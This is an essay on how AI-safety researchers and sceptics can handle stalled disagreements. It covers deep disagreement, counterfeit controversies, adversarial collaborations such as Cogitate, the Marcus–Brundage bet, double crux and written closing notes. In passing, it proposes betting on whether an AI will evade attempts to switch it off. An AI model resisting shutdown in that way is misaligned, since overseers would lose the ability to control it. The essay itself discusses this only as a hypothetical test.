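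The term "deep disagreement" comes from Fogelin (2005), *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985. Fogelin calls an argument normal when the people in it share background knowledge, preferences and ways of settling disagreements. For example, people arguing about whether to buy the fish or the ice cream last know the same roads and prefer fresh fish to rotten fish. People who disagree about how many triples a baseball player hit last year can look it up in the record book.

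In what Fogelin calls a deep disagreement, even careful and unbiased people fail to agree because they start from different "framework propositions", basic commitments that usually stay in the background. His example is abortion. Two people may both believe that human life is sacred and agree on when a fetus's heart starts to beat, but still disagree about whether the fetus is a person. Fogelin concludes that argument can't resolve such a dispute, because arguing depends on a shared background that the two sides don't have. A heated or endless disagreement isn't necessarily deep, since one person may just be pig-headed, which an impartial spectator could recognize.

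The philosopher Richard Feldman replied that people can resolve deep disagreements as rationally as any others. If neither side has a good argument for its own framework, both should suspend judgement. They would then no longer disagree, although the question would remain open. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, considers this resolution rather superficial. Fogelin worried that people might lack enough common ground to argue at all, and they would still lack it after suspending judgement.

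Feldman's answer also has limited use for AI risk, since officials would still have to decide whether to slow AI development down.

Other philosophers doubt that deep disagreements are as hopeless as Fogelin suggests. Pritchard, in *Wittgensteinian hinge epistemology and deep disagreement*, accepts that people don't hold their most basic commitments for reasons, but denies that this leaves no common standard for judging their views. Fogelin took his idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's late notes, and Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, uses Wittgenstein's own cases to show that reason can sometimes help resolve such disputes. Fogelin also warned against assuming that deep disagreements are common.

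The dispute over AI risk seems to be fundamental on only some points. Most people on both sides accept records of past forecasts, bug reports and measurements of what AI systems can do as evidence. They disagree more fundamentally about whether a long theoretical argument can justify a high credence in something that has never happened. A researcher can test for this kind of disagreement by asking the critic what they could look up or measure to settle the point. If the critic suggests something the researcher accepts, the disagreement is a normal one. If neither can think of anything the other would accept, repeating the same arguments probably won't help.

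### Motives in place of claims

People in a failing argument often stop discussing the claim and start discussing each other's motives. Sceptics say that warnings about extinction are a way to attract investors, and worried people say that sceptics are protecting their shares or reputations. A researcher can check how far this has gone by deleting every sentence about the other side's motives, in her own messages as well as the critic's, and seeing how much discussion of the claim remains.

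Counting the word "you" is a poor way to tell whether a disagreement has become unproductive. Zhang and colleagues found more of it in the first replies of conversations that later turned hostile. But on ChangeMyView, Tan and colleagues found more of it in the replies that persuaded people, perhaps because those replies were longer.

Even a bad motive is weak evidence about the quality of an argument. Biddle and Leuschner discuss how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offered $10,000 for research contradicting a major report on climate change, which looks like an attempt to buy results. But scientists often set out to get a particular result, and a desire for fame or money can usefully lead them to research that others have neglected. Research does go wrong when nobody involved cares about the truth, but it is very hard to prove that a particular person doesn't care. Some people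 who deny climate change sincerely believe what they say.

Motives matter when the dispute is about whom to trust. The signers of the statement against Anthropic accused the company of using safety to attract investors. That accusation is partly about Anthropic's motives, so the company's defenders can't dismiss it as a change of subject.

### Dissent that meets no scholarly standard

Some controversies exist only because somebody wants people to think that experts disagree. Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, gives policymakers four ways to recognise them. He imagines waking up one morning convinced that eating kiwi fruit causes lung cancer. He sends out a press release, newspapers repeat it, and worried citizens demand a ban. Weinel asks four questions about such a claim:

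- Does it try to fit in with existing science as far as possible? In 2000 South Africa's health minister sent provincial health departments a book chapter blaming HIV on a conspiracy that included aliens, which plainly doesn't.
- Does the person making it have relevant expertise? Long practical experience can count, as it did for sheep farmers in Cumbria.
- Has anyone done real work to support it, such as an experiment or a systematic set of observations?
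- Are the relevant experts still arguing about it, or have they already rejected or ignored it?

The physicist who attacked the *AI 2027* model does well on this test, even though he came from outside the field and used a pseudonym. He rebuilt the model from its code, and the forecasters argued with him about it. Yudkowsky's warnings twenty years ago would have failed the last question, because most AI researchers ignored them. Weinel wouldn't have called them false for that. He is trying to separate real controversies from counterfeit ones, and he admits that his criteria don't show which side of a real controversy is right.

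Biddle and Leuschner argue that dissent from a scientific conclusion harms science when four conditions hold together: wrongly rejecting the conclusion would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks the field's accepted standards, it protects producers at the expense of the public, and those two groups are largely different people. Tobacco companies' research on smoking is a clear example. They also say such dissent wastes scientists' time. In 2005 a US congressman used a disputed criticism of the climate scientist Michael Mann's work to demand his computer code, funding sources and much else. Mann called answering him "a major time sink".

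Miller (2021), in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, concedes that this account misses some obvious cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, for example, are not protecting drug companies, which make money from treating it. Miller replaces the four conditions with three, any one of which makes dissent inappropriate: it comes from a politically illegitimate process, it would put unfair risks on some people, or its standards of evidence are unworkable.

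His example of an unworkable standard is a study of corn modified to kill a pest. Almost all the ladybirds that ate the corn were dead after eight days. In the next experiment, the industry researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for them. Anyone who tests AI can make the same mistake by stopping as soon as a model looks safe, or the opposite mistake by changing the test until the model misbehaves.

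*On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that harmful dissent depends on skewed research and success in spreading it to the public, shifting attention away from motives and consequences. A researcher who knows the subject well can check whether the research is skewed by reading it.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject this approach. They accept that some dissent does harm, but in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* they call treating dissent as an obstacle to good policy "both misguided and dangerous." One of their reasons, as Miller reports it, is that the two sides of a dispute often disagree about whether anyone has broken the rules. One group sees a signal in data that another considers noise. If a majority is allowed to label its critics illegitimate, it will sometimes silence those who have noticed its mistakes.

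Their warning is especially important for AI risk. Miller's fairness condition depends on who would suffer if the dissenters were wrong. An alignment researcher will say that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives. A sceptic will say that restrictions would deny sick people new treatments, and that alignment researchers are the ones imposing unfair risks. In such cases, Miller advises going with the view that is more likely to rest on knowledge. That works for HIV, but in the AI case the two sides are arguing about which view that is.

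There is also no scientific consensus on AI catastrophe for critics to dissent from. A researcher can use these criteria to decide that one careless post isn't worth a week of her time, but they don't justify calling scepticism about AI risk illegitimate.

### Scoring one dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", have had a long argument with the *AI 2027* team that shows how the signs work in practice. Much of the evidence comes from *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which answers a critique by Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*. In the table, 0 means a sign is absent, 1 means it is partly present, and 2 means it is clear.

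| Sign | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new since the last round | 0 | 0 |
| No near-term test of the main claim | 1 | 1 |
| Failures patched without a new prediction | 0 | 1 |
| Standards that shift or could easily shift | 0 | 1 |
| Misunderstandings that persist | 1 | 1 |
| Motives in place of claims | 0 | 0 |
| No scholarly standard | 0 | 0 |

*AI 2027* makes dated forecasts about what AI will be able to do, which people can check, but nobody can check in advance what a superhuman AI would do with its power. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many readers find their central thesis "almost tautological", and that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt it. They do predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, and tournaments can test this prediction. But they don't say how big a lead would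 be meaningful, so they could easily require a larger one later without noticing the change. Both sides should agree on a figure before they look at any more results.

The third row is the most debatable. The *AI 2027* model's median date moved by more than two years, which a sceptic might call a patch. The row gets a 0 because the change came mostly from fixing errors that critics had found, and because the corrected model gives a new date that could also turn out wrong. Kokotajlo has also conceded that his 2021 predictions about AI's effects on society were mostly wrong, although those about the technology did well.

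Narayanan and Kapoor first blamed a cognitive bias for the widespread feeling that people are adopting AI unusually fast. They now think the feeling has a real cause, which is that companies release new abilities to everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They deserve credit for admitting the mistake, but the new explanation barely changes their view that adoption is slow, and they draw no new prediction from it.

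Alexander also had misunderstandings with Narayanan and Kapoor. He treats AI's ability to improve itself as a crux. They hardly discussed it in their essay because they think obstacles outside the technology would hold AI back anyway, and they accept that they should have said so more clearly. When they wrote that people are already close to the limit in forecasting, Alexander answered that evolution had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters, but they had meant people with training, data and computers. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the exchange, and Alexander might describe it differently.

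The misunderstanding about forecasting looks resolvable, since it concerns what one phrase meant. The disagreement over scenarios may go deeper. The *AI 2027* team asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 and sees it as a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor won't say. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that writing such scenarios only makes sense within the *AI 2027* team's worldview.

The individual rows are more useful than the totals. Neither side has resorted to attacking motives, and both keep producing new arguments, so the dispute as a whole hasn't stalled. But on how fast people are adopting AI, Narayanan and Kapoor report that each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence comes in. One side cites how many people have access, while the other cites the fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users who used its "thinking" models on a given day almost a year after they came out. Debating adoption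 further would be unproductive until the two sides agree on what to measure.

### Why a stall doesn't show that the critic is wrong

When a critic fails to persuade a researcher after a long exchange, how much she can infer from his failure depends on how likely he was to persuade her if he was right.

Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that he is right, and that the exchange would certainly stall if he is wrong. If she listens so well that a correct critic would have persuaded her half the time, the stall lowers the chance that he is right to

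0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 11%.

If a correct critic would have persuaded her only 5% of the time, her estimate of the chance that her critic is right falls only to 19%. She learns less from his failure to persuade her when she listens less.

Most people probably overestimate how open they are to changing their minds. Even on a forum for people who want their views challenged, most posters weren't persuaded. Tan and colleagues also asked people to read pairs of opinions and guess which poster would change his mind, and their guesses were no better than chance. A researcher may be just as bad at predicting whether she will change her own mind.

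A researcher who has failed to persuade a critic may conclude that further debate is unproductive, but the critic has also failed to persuade her and can conclude the same. The argument over continental drift had stalled by 1940, which gave the people who rejected the theory no more reason to think that continents stand still. A researcher who stops replying should still list the points she hasn't answered as unanswered.

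## What can be done instead of arguing, and when should the argument reopen?

When a researcher and a critic have stopped persuading each other, they may still be able to agree on how to find out who is right. If they can't, they can write down where they disagree and wait for something to change.

### Designing a test together

By one count, there were 29 rival theories of consciousness in 2021, and researchers mostly tested their own. "We are not incentivized to kill our own ideas," the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni told The New York Times (2025). In 2018, she and her colleagues began planning an adversarial collaboration, the Cogitate Consortium, to compare two leading theories directly.

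According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably at the back of the brain. In global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that supporters of both theories helped design. They agreed beforehand which results would count against their theories. Researchers who favoured neither theory then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and analysed the data.

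| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | At the back, as predicted | The prefrontal cortex held the type of picture, but not which face or object it was |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture, as predicted, though not for the direction a face was turned | A burst when the picture appeared, but not the predicted second burst when it vanished |
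| Which areas work in step? | The predicted lasting link within the back of the brain was missing | The predicted brief link to the front was missing on the agreed measure, but appeared on another |

The missing second burst is hard to explain away. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although many responded when the picture appeared. The failure to find the predicted link at the back of the brain is easier to question, because few electrodes were in the early visual areas the prediction was about.

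Neither camp gave up its theory. Ferrante and colleagues had expected this, because they could only test where in the brain each theory places consciousness, and supporters can change the location and keep the central idea. The two camps had agreed in advance how to interpret each result, but neither had agreed to give up its theory if a prediction failed. The consortium gave no overall verdict, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace supporters have published their own interpretation of the data.

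The trial didn't calm the field either. A few months after the consortium presented its first results in 2023, 124 experts signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the trial, told The New York Times that the best we can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". But each camp now has a specific failure to explain, and the two are still working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test planned in monkeys and mice, and its authors include leading supporters of both theories.

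Other joint tests have had similar results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who took part in 13 of them. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own. Yet 27 of the 29 would do it again, and most thought the work was better than their usual research. They recommended choosing an opponent with some humility, appointing a neutral arbiter, and writing everything down in advance. All 29 came from projects that had succeeded or nearly finished, so people with worse experiences are missing.

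Agreeing on what to measure can be the hardest part. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together psychologists who had argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity but all accepted only one, which was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. On that measure, in studies of 6,181 people, conservatives were more rigid by only about 0.05 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time.

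Opponents can also compromise on a test that neither side cares much about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can leave researchers testing predictions that are peripheral to all of the theories. Joint tests are also slow. Cogitate took seven years from planning to publication, and AI systems change a great deal within months.

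AI might speed up the design stage. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it in a dispute about why people overestimate how many faces in a crowd belong to a minority. Language models extracted each side's claims from the published debate, identified the main disagreements and proposed experiments, which the researchers then refined and ran. Participants overestimated even more when the minority in the crowd was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged. The study didn't include a comparison with a collaboration that didn't use AI, so the convergence may have come from a well-chosen question.

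The adversarial collaboration on AI risk produced questions to be settled by later events, but no experiment. An alignment researcher and a sceptic could test an AI system together. If the sceptic helped to choose the task, he would have little reason to complain later that she had set the system up to fail. Before the test, she could specify what would show that the system had recognised it. As in Cogitate, they would also agree beforehand how to interpret each result. They should also write down how much each result would change the probability they assign to a catastrophe.

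### Bets and dated forecasts

A bet takes much less effort. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI wouldn't be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage list the tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Ordinary adults can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others need an expert, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, or turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check. The last three are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little or no human involvement.

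If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If p is the chance that AI succeeds, Brundage breaks even when

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p), which gives p = 0.91.

By offering these terms, he was telling everyone that he was more than 91% sure. Marcus only had to think the chance was below 91%, so nobody can tell from his acceptance how sceptical he was. (Both men have also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner in effect decides where all $22,000 goes.)

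AI can't reach eight without doing at least one of the three prize-calibre tasks. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will therefore probably have to decide what counts as Pulitzer-calibre, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a given book qualifies.

In December 2026 the bet is still open, with about a year to run. On 2 September, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". Marcus is one of the bettors, so his count is not a ruling, and he made it before the autumn's results in mathematics. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

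The proof bears on two of the tasks but doesn't settle either. It makes converting proofs look much easier, though the terms require AI to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. It is also a discovery of the highest order, but Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that Alpöge guided the AI extensively over months. Marcus wasn't writing about the bet, but the judges would have to decide whether that guidance counts as "little or no human involvement".

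A similar bet has already ended. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave Tamay Besiroglu, one of the founders of Mechanize, three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in one of the field's top journals. Litt conceded in August 2026 because he expected AI to do this very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he explains that he had wrongly assumed AI would need more of a human mathematician's skills, when its superhuman abilities in some areas made up for the skills it still lacked.

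People can also keep their theory after losing a bet. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that within 25 years scientists would find out how the brain produces consciousness. According to Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?*, he conceded in 2023, when the consortium presented its first results. He still prefers integrated information theory.

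Bets need criteria that outsiders can check, and these may not match what the bettors disagree about. In *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) used the revenues of three AI companies as their criteria. Marcus thought that if he lost, it would mostly be for reasons such as fraud or internal turmoil at one of the companies, and they would learn little about the market from that.

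Bets on extinction have a worse problem, because nobody can collect afterwards. One way round this is to pay the worried person first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. This amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank at a lower rate, he would do better to do that, since the bank couldn't collect after the end of the world either. Caplan might expect a similar return from shares. The terms are therefore better evidence about interest rates than about how likely either man thinks extinction is. Two people who disagree about extinction would learn more from betting on an earlier event, such as whether an AI will evade attempts to switch it off.

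### Looking for a double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method for finding such events. Two people first state their disagreement precisely enough that both would recognise the answer. Each then looks for beliefs that, if false, would change their mind about the original question. If they disagree about a claim, and learning they were wrong about it would change either person's mind, that claim is a double crux. They discuss it instead of the original question, and if it is still too hard to settle, they look for a double crux for that claim.

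Reactions to the Riemann proof suggest a question that Yudkowsky and Marcus could investigate instead of arguing. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Marcus thinks the methods worked because a computer can check a proof, and that such checking is hard to achieve outside mathematics. Since both seem to agree that checkable answers matter, they could ask whether AI research is more like mathematics or more like medicine, and look at how well AI does on research whose results no program can score. The answer might change both men's expectations about the speed of progress, though probably not Marcus's view that AI won't kill everyone.

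There is little evidence that double crux works. Most of it comes from people who teach or use the method, and people who enjoy such conversations are more likely to try it. The closest thing to a test is the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which the best crux was expected to close only about 5% of a typical gap.

Many beliefs may not have a crux. Suppose a researcher started with odds of 1 to 128 that AI will cause a catastrophe, and five separate considerations each doubled those odds, bringing them to 1 to 4, or 20%. If a critic talks her out of any one of the five, her odds only fall to 1 to 8, or 11%. She would still think the risk was serious, so no single claim would change her mind, and even an honest search for one would fail. She and the critic would have to go through all five.

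### Answering an objection once

A researcher can answer common objections once, in public, and send people the link. Yoshua Bengio's July 2024 essay "Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously" answers about a dozen, including the claims that human-level AI is centuries away, that companies will only build well-behaved systems, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, and that treaties can't work.

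A researcher who answers the same objection 30 times a year, at two hours a reply, spends 60 hours on it. A careful standing reply might take 20 hours to write and a few minutes to send each time. Readers also get a better answer than she could write on a busy afternoon. Nobody seems to have measured how many sceptics Bengio's essay persuaded, but it would save him time even if it persuaded none.

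A standing reply goes out of date, though, and it can make its author lazy. In 2024 Bengio was writing for people who doubted that AI would ever do serious mathematics. A critic today is more likely to accept that it can and ask whether the methods will work anywhere else, which the old reply doesn't address. A researcher should date her reply, revise it once a year, and respond properly when a critic explains what it misses.

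### Working together while disagreeing

A researcher and a critic can sometimes support the same policy without settling the main question. Marcus thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy, yet in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) he calls for more than self-regulation by companies. Many alignment researchers would agree with him on that. Marcus also partly agrees with Brundage, his opponent in the bet. Brundage expects very rapid progress and thinks there should be "brakes" on it, and Marcus worries about rapid progress unless work on aligning AI with human values keeps up. The *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams likewise found several policies they could both support.

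Such alliances are easiest when the policy imposes little burden. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. For a researcher who puts the risk at 20%, that is a reduction of 2 percentage points. For a sceptic who puts it at 0.1%, the reduction is a hundredth of a point, so he needs another reason to support the rule, perhaps that it would also prevent fraud. If the rule becomes more burdensome, he will probably drop out first. They should tell each other their reasons at the start, so that neither feels betrayed later.

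They may also both lose. On the day of the PBS interview, President Trump met technology executives and said that the United States must not lose its lead over China.

### How to close a discussion

If none of this is possible, or the researcher has no time for it, she can close the discussion. A good closing note states the disagreement in words that the critic would accept, gives both people's credences, and lists the points she hasn't answered. It also names reopening conditions, which are events or arguments that would make the discussion worth resuming. For example:

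> 5 December 2026. We disagree about whether AI will be able to run research projects in our field from start to finish, without human help, by the end of 2029. I put the chance at 60% and you put it at 10%. I haven't answered your point that all my examples had results a program could check. I don't plan to reply again for now, but I will come back to this if, by the end of 2027, AI has completed either fewer than 5 or at least 15 of the 20 test projects we have both approved. In the first case I would lower my estimate to 30%, and in the second you have said you would raise yours to 40%. I will also come back to this if anyone finds a mistake in my forecast that moves its median date by more than a year. I will reread this note in January 2028, whatever has happened.

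The note includes a result that would count against each of them, and it leaves room for a new argument as well as new events. The researcher can also use it to check her own numbers. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that AI completes fewer than five projects, her estimate after any other result should average 70%, because

0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 70% = 60%.

If she wouldn't go above 60% even when AI does well, her present estimate is too high.

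The note records what each person would conclude from an event, because naming the event isn't enough. Yudkowsky wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI more often than any other challenge. When the proof came, he compared it to a private company announcing that it had partly enriched a million tons of uranium. Marcus compared it to a computer beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which he thinks changed little outside chess. If both had written down beforehand what a proof would mean, at least one of them would now have to explain himself.

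The conditions for reopening the discussion also have to be realistic. If a researcher promises to reopen it when three Nobel laureates change their minds, she has in effect refused. Minsky and Papert could have named a general method for training networks with extra layers as their condition, and their dispute would then have reopened in 1986.

### What a field loses when it stops listening

A closing note saves one researcher's time, but if everyone in a small field closes the same discussions, nobody will notice when a critic turns out to be right. AI safety is at some risk of this. One reason David Krueger heard for not publishing in the usual venues was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Transformer also reports a complaint from researchers who study language processing that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work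 inside) don't engage with mainstream venues and so keep reinventing existing methods.

The case for moving fast is strong too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, points out that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Traditional peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers hand the papers to ChatGPT. Online forums can give a researcher detailed comments within days. But most of those comments come from people who share her assumptions, so they are better at finding errors in her reasoning than in the assumptions themselves.

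Teams could take turns reading critics. Suppose a critique takes ten hours to study and has a 2% chance of saving any given researcher 100 hours of misdirected work. Reading it saves her two hours on average, less than the ten it takes, so each researcher deciding only for herself would be right to skip it. But if 50 researchers rely on the same assumption, and one of them reads the critique and tells the rest, together they save 100 hours on average for the ten she spent.

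Each month, the person on duty should write a page on the best critique and say what the team would do differently if it were correct. Someone else on the team should have to answer the page, because otherwise no one will read it. People who trained together tend to overlook the same things, so one turn in four could go to a paid outsider, preferably someone who thinks the team is wrong.

The team should keep its closing notes in one place and count how many discussions it reopens. If it has closed 40 discussions and each had an independent 10% chance of reopening by now, the chance that none has reopened is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. A team that has reopened none of its 40 should suspect that its conditions for reopening are too strict or that nobody has been checking them.
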